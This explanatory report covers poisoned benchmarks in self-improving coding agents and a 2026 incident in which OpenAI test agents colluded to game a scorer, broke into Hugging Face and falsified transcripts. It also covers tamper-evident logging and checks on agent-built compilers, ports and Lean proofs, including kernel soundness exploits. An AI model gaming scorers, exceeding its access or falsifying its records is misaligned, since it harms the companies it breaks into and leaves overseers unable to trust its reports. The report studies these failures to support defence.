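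Two decisions in one experiment are weak evidence of how often such a reviewer would be right. The rule the reviewer demanded was also weak. It required code to try a verified connection first and fall back to an unverified one if that failed. An impostor's certificate would fail verification, and the program would then connect to the impostor anyway.

Both the committee and the new reviewer accepted the benchmark's requirements as a reason for the change. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that the system enforces regardless of the score. Showing the reviewer only the proposed edit, without the transcript or the score, might also help, although they didn't test this.

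Robeyns and colleagues suggested adding safety tests to SICA's benchmarks that each agent must pass before it can edit the next one. This would make security part of the score instead of leaving it to a reviewer's judgement. But the tests would work only if they triggered the flaw, and the general security benchmark did so only about half the time.

### How close is this to Thompson's attack?

The attack resembles Thompson's mainly in its effect, since a tool that was once clean goes on producing insecure programs after the original cause is gone. It works quite differently:

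| | Thompson's compiler | Roesner and Kohno's agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The compiler | The benchmark |
| Where the flaw is | In machine code, with no trace in the source | In readable tools and instructions |
| How reliable the attack is | It works every time | It depends on the system, the model and the flaw |
| Why the flaw persists | The compiler reinserts it at every rebuild | New agents inherit it, and the tests don't penalise it |
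| How to find it | Compare binaries with the help of a second compiler | Read the agent's files or scan the code it writes |
| How to remove it | Start from a clean compiler binary | Delete the instruction or return to the original agent |

The difference in how the flaws persist matters most for recovery. Once someone deletes an agent's bad instruction, the agent would have a reason to write it again only if someone restored the poisoned benchmark or added a similar one.

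*EVOMAL* (2026) describes an attack closer to Thompson's. It targets coding agents that keep a library of small programs they have written for reuse. The agent reads a malicious program, imitates it in a new program of its own, and stores the result in the library, where it may later read and imitate that program too. Deleting the attacker's original program would leave the agent's copies behind. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) also studies poisoned tasks, in four frameworks whose agents save what they learn as reusable skills.

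### Inspecting an evolved scaffold

Ordinary code review would have caught the certificate flaw. The insecure setting is well known, and Roesner and Kohno expect standard security scanners to find it easily. They also expect attackers to look for subtler flaws, but those may be harder to spread, as the hidden backdoor was.

A reviewer has to read the agent's written instructions as well as its code, because the flaw in SICA and Hyperagents was in those instructions. Agents may also create new places to store instructions. Zhang and colleagues report that their Hyperagents created a memory file without being told to, and filled it with conclusions and plans for later generations. A bad rule in that file could influence every later edit. The reviewer should compare all these files with the original agent's, not just the parent's, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine's logging code.

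Reading alone can still mislead, as SICA's reasonable-sounding rule about self-signed certificates did. The reviewer also needs to give the agent tasks, phrased the way users phrase them, and examine the code it writes. When Roesner and Kohno tested the agents with the token flaw on tasks whose names suggested security, such as authenticating a user, the code was always safe. The tool in the modified Darwin Gödel Machine turned the signature check off for words like "read" and left it on for words like "verify". A reviewer who tried only tasks that sounded like security work would have missed the flaw. The certificate flaw was less selective, and a contaminated Hyperagents agent skipped the certificate check even in a function named `secure_fetch`.

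The most direct way to test certificate checking is to point the finished program at a server with an invalid certificate and confirm that the program refuses to connect. The reviewer should run this test outside the self-improvement loop, so that the benchmark score can't influence the result.

Evolved agents may also be used on tasks very different from the ones that shaped them. Zhang and colleagues used meta agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to improve agents that grade mathematical proofs. The best agents reached a median accuracy of 63%, compared with zero when the original meta agent did the editing. Useful habits clearly carry over to new fields, but Roesner and Kohno's certificate instruction was in the task agent, so their experiment doesn't show whether a flaw in a meta agent would too. A team that adopts someone else's evolved agent should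 still find out which benchmarks shaped it.

These inspections rely on the underlying model being sound. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can cause coding agents to run malicious code. Such a flaw is in the model's parameters, so reading the scaffold will not reveal it, and restoring the original scaffold will not remove it.

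## Agents' transcripts as evidence: the July 2026 OpenAI incident

When an agent's files don't explain its behaviour, investigators have to study what it did, usually relying mainly on its transcript. In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to reconstruct the attack partly from records on machines the agents had been able to change.

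METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the records. OpenAI published its own technical report in August, on the same day as METR's.

### What the agents did

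The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit security flaws. Each task names one flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in this way. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

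OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents and meant to isolate them from one another. But they all installed software from the same internal server, and on 8 July some of them found they could leave messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating had spoiled METR's time-horizon test in June.

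The agents spent much of their joint work trying to defeat the automated scorer. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the secret string. OpenAI's version ran no such check. Many agents hoped to learn more about the scorer at Hugging Face, and about 700 joined the attack there. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also looked into falsifying their own transcripts.

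Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the same account in its own investigation. These matches are strong evidence that the two companies were looking at the same attack, because they had collected their records separately.

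### The records and who held them

Investigators had three main sources:

| Record | Who held it | What it contained | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the attack | Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions | Came from a sandbox the agents had used |
| Message board | OpenAI | 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files | Agents could probably have edited it before OpenAI copied it |
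| Transcripts | OpenAI | Actions and reasoning of about 1,300 agents | Missing stretches and some false entries |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using language models to analyse the attack log. The company later explained, in an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that it recovered the agent's actions from its logs on a code sandbox. The log therefore covers only what Hugging Face could recover, which may not be everything the agents did.

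Hugging Face inferred from its evidence that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. METR, which could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. In an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% mainly wanted this, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. These percentages are rough, because a language model classified the motives and METR had no time to check the results closely. Still, the two motives would have been hard to tell apart from a list of actions alone, because an agent would download the same private files for either reason.

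OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that ran it, so they could probably have changed or deleted messages. METR found agents that had tried this earlier, but none that had succeeded. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them, but it can't rule them out. It saw no transcripts from the final days before the copy.

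Some transcripts were also incomplete, either because they ended early or because a technical reset had returned the agent to an earlier state and erased its recent history. To estimate how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 and linked each of six more to a particular agent. Two of those six came from an agent that had been reset. Its transcript no longer showed it writing the messages, but did show it reading them later and reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

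This test works because the board and the transcripts are separate records, so one can expose a gap in the other. The test can't reveal conversations held elsewhere. METR knew of several other channels, though it believes they carried only a small share of the traffic.

### How later data changed the findings

METR's first visit was supposed to be the only one. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and each time they could draw firmer conclusions:

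| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% of the agents' activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% of activity on the board |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. METR tried to trace a sample of 15 messages about the attack to their senders, but could do so for only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and agreed that most of the activity was missing. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant week that mentioned the board's location. An outsider can judge this rule more easily than a selection based on what OpenAI already thought was important.

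METR used the larger set to correct some basic misunderstandings. It had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but PHASEONE was an agent that had organised much of the work. METR did not learn until the last visit that some transcripts contained false entries, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

METR found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it noticed were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out more careful falsification, which would be harder to see. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI provided the transcripts that contained the false entries. OpenAI may be referring to different logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

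### Reading the transcripts with the same model

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read in six days. METR therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR had another copy of Sol review the case, and that copy suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

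METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, described the AI analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis, but they aren't confident they would have caught any. Thompson's problem applies directly because METR used a model to inspect the behaviour of other copies of the same model. People checked selected passages by hand, which reduces the risk for those passages but not for passages Sol never flagged.

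OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could see. METR could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction, but it had no independent copy to compare them with. OpenAI also set the dates and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR acknowledges that some of its editing decisions took account of the risk that companies might stop inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its conclusions.

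### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can find another text with the same fingerprint in any realistic amount of time. In a hash chain, each new fingerprint is computed from the new entry and the previous fingerprint.

Suppose a harness logs an agent's work on the invoice-date function. The fingerprints below are invented, and real ones are much longer:

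```
entry 1: "20 tests run, 18 passed"   f1 = hash(entry 1)        = 7c1e
entry 2: "agent edited the tests"    f2 = hash(f1 + entry 2)   = a904
entry 3: "19 tests run, 19 passed"   f3 = hash(f2 + entry 3)   = 31d8
```

If the agent changes entry 2 to "agent edited the function", the entry no longer matches a904. The agent can replace a904 with the correct new fingerprint, say e62b, but then 31d8 is wrong, because the harness calculated it from a904. So the agent also has to recalculate f3, which becomes 5f90.

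A computer can do this almost instantly, even for a long log. If the agent can write to the machine that holds the whole chain, a reviewer may find a consistent chain that the agent rebuilt a minute ago. The chain becomes useful when someone else has saved a copy of f3. The reviewer can then see that the log ends in 5f90 instead of 31d8, so something has changed. That one saved fingerprint is enough to reveal a change to any of the three entries, or the deletion of one.

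The match shows only that the log hasn't changed since the outsider saved the fingerprint. If the harness sends out a fingerprint every hour, the agent has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries. A match also doesn't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. If entry 1 had wrongly recorded that all 20 tests passed, the chain would preserve the mistake. The chain wouldn't have exposed the false entries in OpenAI's transcripts either, because they were already false when they were written.

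But a chain could have let METR rely less on OpenAI's word. If OpenAI had sent fingerprints of its transcripts to an outside organisation during the tests, the investigators could have checked that nobody had altered the transcripts since. If a single chain had covered every agent, they could also have checked whether any transcripts were missing.

### Append-only logs held by someone else

An append-only log accepts new entries but provides no way to change or delete old ones. For an agent's log, a machine the agent doesn't control has to enforce this restriction. A 2026 preprint by Qin, Schmotz and colleagues found that agents could alter logs kept within their reach. In the July incident, agents often edited log files on their own machines, but METR notes that a different mechanism recorded the transcripts it read, so the edits didn't affect those transcripts.

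If the log's operator is honest and the machine is secure, the log shows which entries arrived, when, and in what order. The operator might alter the log, so it helps to add a hash chain and give the latest fingerprint to several people. The log still can't show that an entry was true or that the sender reported everything. Numbering the entries reveals any that were lost in transit, but not events that the harness never recorded.

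In another case, a public wiki served as something close to an append-only log. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on the wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and shared answers to a web research task. The researchers think these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. They rebuilt most of the deleted pages from the site's edit history, but a few were lost because the site doesn't save very small edits. The researchers could read the agents' posts but not their reasoning, which remains inside OpenAI, so they had less evidence of why the agents wrote what they did.

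### Signed provenance records

A provenance record is a signed statement of the inputs and process that produced a file. The signer signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is valid and that the statement hasn't changed since it was signed.

The open-source framework in-toto applies this to each step in making a piece of software. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and the keys allowed to sign for each one. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record with the fingerprints of the files that went in and came out. For the invoice function, one such record might contain:

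```
step:     run the tests
inputs:   date function  4b70     test file  c2d9
output:   test report    88e1
signed:   the company's test server
```

A reviewer who knows the fingerprint of the original test file can see at once whether the server used that file. If the agent had deleted the February test, the fingerprint would be different. The reviewer can also check that the function the company is about to release is still 4b70, the version the server tested.

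SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for systems that build software. Its first build level requires a provenance record, and the second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to keep builds separate from one another and keep the signing key away from the code it builds. The third level is especially important with agents, because an agent often writes the build script and could misuse the key.

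OpenAI reports that the agents in the July incident obtained a signing key from the package server and used it to make administrator credentials, which the server accepted as genuine. The signatures were mathematically valid, so checking them could not reveal that the key had been stolen.

On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted in another's name, the agents also began to sign important messages to one another. METR counted 19 agents that published keys and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. A signature could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but nothing showed that whoever first published a key under a name was entitled to that name. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

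In-toto addresses the first of these problems through the owner's plan, which specifies in advance whose key is accepted. But in-toto certifies only that a particular key signed a particular statement, so its record, like Basu's tool receipts, may contain a false test result.

### What outside logging costs

A fingerprint made with SHA-256, a widely used hash function, takes up 32 bytes, so sending one every second adds up to less than 3 MB a day. Complete transcripts need far more space, and they often contain passwords, customer data or trade secrets. A company can keep its transcripts and send out only the fingerprints, which reveal almost nothing about a long text. But if the company loses a transcript or refuses to hand it over, nobody can recover it from its fingerprint.

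Outside logging can also slow an agent down. If the agent has to wait for confirmation of each entry, a fault in the logging service stops its work. If it doesn't wait, the last entries before a crash may never arrive, and investigators often need those most. A reasonable compromise is to wait only before actions that are hard to undo, such as paying an invoice.

The agent could also attack the logging service. OpenAI provided its package server so that agents could install software without contacting the internet, but the agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. If agents could read each other's log entries, they could use the log to exchange messages too. The service should accept entries and return only a confirmation.

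For a large incident, reading the records may cost more than keeping them, and hash chains and signatures do not reduce the cost of reading. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went towards analysing the message board.

### Agents that leave readable traces

Many teams may not need these protections yet, because current agents tend to leave plenty of evidence in plain text. OpenAI found that its models were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the scorer. METR searched for agents that had manipulated their written reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. It also found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that reads models' reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than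 a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

This openness may not last. The agents were trying to fool a scorer they thought would check their actions, and one wondered whether its thoughts were logged. An agent that expected someone to read its reasoning might write less of it down. AISI has already found that other models' reasoning often did not mention their cheating.

Investigators also can't count the falsifications they failed to notice. METR argues, sensibly, that there weren't many serious ones. The tests it found were crude, and tampering that leaves no trace is much harder, so if agents had managed it, METR should also have found some attempts of middling quality. The argument is weaker for the days after 13 July, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems and METR had no transcripts.

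Better records, such as a tamper-proof log, would not have fixed OpenAI's slow response, because they would have given the same people the same information. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced unusual network activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. Staff replaced the server and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July.

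## Agent-written compilers, ports and proofs checked by outside tools

OpenAI found that reading an agent's records is slow and easy to get wrong, so it helps when a reviewer can check the finished work without them. In 2026, agents wrote nearly all of a C compiler, a new version of the JavaScript tool Bun, and a proof of a well-known conjecture in quantum computing. In all three projects, much of the checking relied on tests or tools that people had made before the agents started.

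### A C compiler tested against GCC

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access. Their compiler is 100,000 lines long and can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

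Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. He found existing test suites for compilers and wrote scripts that build open-source programs. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added an automatic check on every change.

The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most of these suites, including GCC's "torture" suite. The original tests already existed, so they could not reflect any misunderstanding the agents had about the rules of C. Carlini doesn't say whether the agents could edit their copies of the tests, but he has released the compiler's source code, so anyone can build it and run the original suites.

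The Linux kernel was harder to use as a test. A suite has hundreds of separate tests, so each agent can work on a different failure. The kernel is one enormous program, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got around this with GCC, the established compiler:

```
compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC
compile the remaining files with the new compiler
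if the kernel works:  the fault is not in the remaining files
if it fails:          recompile some of them with GCC and try again
```

If the new compiler compiles 64 files and makes a mistake in one, an agent can find the bad file in six attempts by switching half of the suspect files to GCC each time. Agents with different random selections of files find different bugs and can fix them in parallel. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

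This use of GCC is a much looser check than diverse double-compiling, because the only test is whether the kernel works. A mistake in code that the kernel doesn't run during the test would go unnoticed.

### Work that the compiler passed to GCC

The agents' compiler also uses GCC for some of its work. On x86 processors, Linux starts in 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit into 32 KB. The agents' compiler produces more than 60 KB of code for this stage, so it uses GCC instead. Carlini calls this cheating and lists it among the project's limitations. He also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, for the demonstration video because the agents' versions were still buggy.

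A kernel that boots is therefore weak evidence about which compiler built it. A tester could check by removing GCC from the machine, which would make the build fail on an x86 processor. The same precaution applies whenever a trusted program supplies the right answers, because a product that can call that program can pass without doing the work, as o3 did when it found the correct answer in the harness's memory.

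For the same reason, this compiler would make a poor second compiler for checking GCC with Wheeler's method, even though $20,000 is a low price for a compiler written from scratch. It would first have to work without GCC's help and be able to compile GCC, which isn't among the programs Carlini lists.

The tests also didn't cover some qualities that matter to users. The compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Some projects don't compile, and Carlini's attempts to fix the remaining problems frequently broke something else. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, read the code and was generally impressed. But Carlini, who used to break into companies' products to test their security, worries about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified. He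 warns that it's easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

### A million assertions for Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs, including Claude Code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, and many of Bun's crashes came from code that used memory after releasing it. The Rust compiler rejects most such mistakes. In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. He puts the cost at about $165,000 (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

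Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others reviewed it for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught real errors, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. But they were the same model as the translator, so Sumner also needed a check that didn't depend on Claude.

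Bun's existing test suite provided one. The tests are TypeScript programs that run on Bun and check the results, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in:

| Platform | Tests | Assertions checked |
|---|---|---|
| Linux (Debian 13) | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS 14 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows 2019 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

Sumner merged the Rust version once every test passed on all platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked by hand that the tests were actually running.

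He doesn't mention any restriction that kept the agents from editing the tests. The agents worked in full copies of the project, which normally include the test files. A count of skipped and deleted tests wouldn't reveal a test that had been weakened.

Some tests may have needed to change. One gave Bun a configuration file with tables nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error, because the old version couldn't handle that depth. The Rust version used less memory per level and could read the file, so this improvement made the test fail. Sumner doesn't say how the team resolved this.

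At an earlier stage, when the agents' goal was only to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but don't do the work. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the stubs stopped appearing within hours. The later test runs were a second safeguard, but only for functions the tests used.

### Nineteen regressions

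By July, the team knew of 19 things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust version. It has fixed them all. Sumner describes four:

| What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|
| Live updating of web pages failed in some React projects | Rust removes debugging checks from release builds, and one check contained code that had to run |
| Bun crashed on some text with an odd number of bytes | The Zig code ignored the last byte, but the Rust function treated it as a fatal error |
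| Large projects exceeded a limit on stored file names | The translation used a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048, so the limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272 |
| The package name `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr` | The Rust version handled colour codes after inserting the name instead of before |

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. People had built up the tests around a Zig program, so they had little reason to check whether code inside a debugging check still ran in the release build. A test would have needed more than 270,000 file names to catch the lower limit on them.

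The true number of regressions is probably higher, because Sumner was writing before the first full release of the Rust version. However, Claude Code had been using it since mid-June, and he says hardly anyone noticed. The test suite's more than one million assertions also did not prevent 128 older Bun bugs, which the Rust version fixes but which are still present in the last Zig release. The number of assertions is a poor measure of coverage, since a loop can check nearly the same thing thousands of times.

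After the merge, the team added a fuzzer, a program that feeds Bun's parsers unusual inputs and checks for failures. It has run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. A fuzzer can detect a crash without being given the correct output, but it could detect an extra "r" in a package name only if someone had specified the correct name.

The Rust compiler's check is narrower but more thorough. For ordinary Rust code, it rules out the use of released memory for every possible input. Programmers can suspend some of its rules inside a block marked `unsafe`, and about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in such blocks. An agent could use `unsafe` to get past the compiler, but anyone can search for the word and review those blocks.

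### Accepting a proof without trusting its author

A proof assistant can check a much wider range of claims than a compiler, provided that someone writes them in a formal language. Lean is a widely used proof assistant. Here is a complete theorem and its proof in Lean:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. `h` stands for a proof of "A and B". The second line builds the proof of "B and A" from the two halves of `h`.

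A part of Lean called the kernel checks this. It determines that `h.right` proves B and `h.left` proves A. Under its rules, a proof of B paired with a proof of A is a proof of "B and A", which matches the first line, so it accepts the theorem. If the halves were in the opposite order, the kernel would find a proof of A where it needed a proof of B, and reject the proof.

The kernel checks each step of a long proof by the same fixed rules it uses for a short one. A person, a search program or a language model can find the proof by any method. The kernel is small compared with the rest of the software used to write proofs, which can contain mistakes without letting a false theorem pass.

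The kernel also doesn't need to be secret, unlike a sealed audit. An agent can read the kernel's code and run it any number of times. If the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof, this access only helps the agent find its mistakes.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), on the third day of the run its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof that Lean accepted.

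The conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are n bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the value when that bit flips. PSI gives this example:

```
f = 0.1 + 0.5·x4 + 0.2·x1·x2 + 0.1·x3
```

Flipping x4 always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x3 changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Let d be the polynomial's degree, which is 2 here, and v its variance, a measure of how much its value varies across inputs. By the theorem, at least one bit has influence at least (v/d)ᶜ, where the power c is the same for every polynomial, however many bits it has.

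This matters for quantum computing because a polynomial of this kind gives the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading its input a limited number of times. An ordinary computer can predict the answer by repeatedly reading the most influential bit. So for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one, except on a small fraction of inputs.

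Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, believed the proof before he understood it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), he says this was because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it. Four of those experts published an explanation, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), the day after PSI's announcement. It proves a slightly weaker bound to make the main ideas clearer, so other mathematicians can now follow the argument. The four used Anthropic's public models while preparing it, so their reading was not entirely separate from AI.

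The certificate guards against errors that mathematicians can miss. In 2019, two mathematicians announced a proof of the same conjecture but withdrew it because a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, as Aaronson notes in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. If they had tried to write the lemma in Lean, they would have got stuck at the faulty step.

### Does the formal statement match the conjecture?

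Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement in the file, and in PSI's case AI models wrote both the statement and the proof. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that PSI's documentation leaves it to a human reader to confirm that the statement matches the published conjecture.

A small change in wording can remove most of the difficulty. Compare these two versions:

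```
the conjecture:  one power c works for all n, d and polynomials
too weak:        for each n, some power c works for all d and polynomials
```

In the second version, c may grow with the number of bits. By a standard inequality, the influences of all n bits add up to at least 4v, so at least one bit has an influence of 4v/n or more. A large enough c makes (v/d)ᶜ smaller than that, which proves this version. The kernel would accept a proof of either version, but only a proof of the first would settle the question about quantum computers.

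The reader has to check only the statement and the definitions it uses, which is much less than the full proof. This works well when the statement is short and many experts know what it should say, but less well when the definitions are new or hundreds of lines long.

PSI's documentation also mentions that nobody checked the accompanying paper by machine, and that one theorem depends on another group's result that nobody has formalised. To accept that theorem, a reader also has to trust that result.

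### Axioms and the machine that runs the check

Lean lets an author assume something without proof by declaring it as an axiom. An author could use this to prove anything:

```
axiom shortcut : False
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := False.elim shortcut
```

The first line assumes a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the kernel accepts the second line. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones. Infobae reports that, according to PSI's documentation, PSI's four final theorems have no gaps or added assumptions.

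A reviewer has to get that list from a trustworthy machine. Lean files can contain metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean processes the file. A malicious metaprogram that shares a process with the kernel could interfere with it, much as o3's submissions interfered with the scorer that called them. A reviewer therefore can't rely on a printed message that the proof is correct if the agent could change the machine that printed it.

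A safer procedure separates the agent's programs from the final check:

```
1. a person reads or writes the statement and its definitions
2. Lean processes the agent's files in a sandbox and exports the proof as data
3. a checker on a clean machine verifies the exported proof
4. the checker confirms that the statement is the one from step 1
5. the checker rejects the proof if it uses any axiom not on a short list
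```

Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs from authors who may be dishonest. The agent takes no part in the final check, so anyone who downloads the proof can repeat the check.

### Kernel bugs in 2026

These precautions assume that the kernel is sound, but in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs that broke that assumption. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious metaprogram could use this bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only from within the same process. Comparator was not affected.

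The second bug was more serious because it worked even against comparator. On 25 July, someone published a repository with a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you eventually reach 1. Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted the proof. Three days later, someone traced the result to a bug.

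Ramana Kumar's proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. When a certain kind of nested data type had a parameter that its contents never used, the kernel dropped the parameter without checking it. As *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains, Lean normally catches the invalid parameter earlier, but a metaprogram can send the definition straight to the kernel. The developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

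Nanoda had an unrelated bug instead, which its developer had only just fixed, and the Collatz proof exploited both bugs. This differs from the shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson found among student programmers. An honest proof is very unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs, but someone who wants a false theorem accepted can look for a bug in each checker and exploit both in one proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

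Faults elsewhere in Lean can also mislead a reader. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as checked because of a bug in a low-level text function. The company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 for code review and stresses that it was not in the kernel.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle. One response is to prove properties of the checker itself. Lean4Lean, a checker for Lean written in Lean, comes with proofs that parts of it are correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already exposed one soundness bug.

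Re-checking with a second kernel is still worthwhile. It takes little effort, and a false proof would then have to pass both programs. It also helps against Thompson's attack, since a compiler backdoor that corrupted Lean's kernel would also have to corrupt a checker written in another language. Infobae reports that two independent implementations of Lean re-checked PSI's proof. The proof came out more than three months after the July fixes, so a reader who uses up-to-date checkers doesn't have to worry about those bugs.

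Sometimes readers have to rely entirely on the checkers. Also in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean checked the code the next day and had "full confidence" in it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* adds that independent mathematicians confirmed the result with several checkers. Although people could not read the proof, they could easily check the statement being proved, because it is short and famous.

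### How much of the intended behaviour each check covers

The kernel's check covers the most, because it applies to every polynomial and every number of bits. The tests for the compiler and Bun cover only the cases that someone wrote down or tried:

| | C compiler | Bun | Aaronson-Ambainis proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Existing test suites, GCC and real programs | Existing test suite and the Rust compiler | Lean's kernel, a second checker and human experts |
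| What passing establishes | The tested programs compile and work | The tested behaviour is unchanged, and code outside `unsafe` blocks avoids most memory errors | The formal statement is true in every case |
| What it leaves open | Other programs, speed | Behaviour that nobody tested | Whether the statement matches the conjecture |
| Known failures | About 1% of tests in most suites, and some projects | 19 regressions, since fixed | None |

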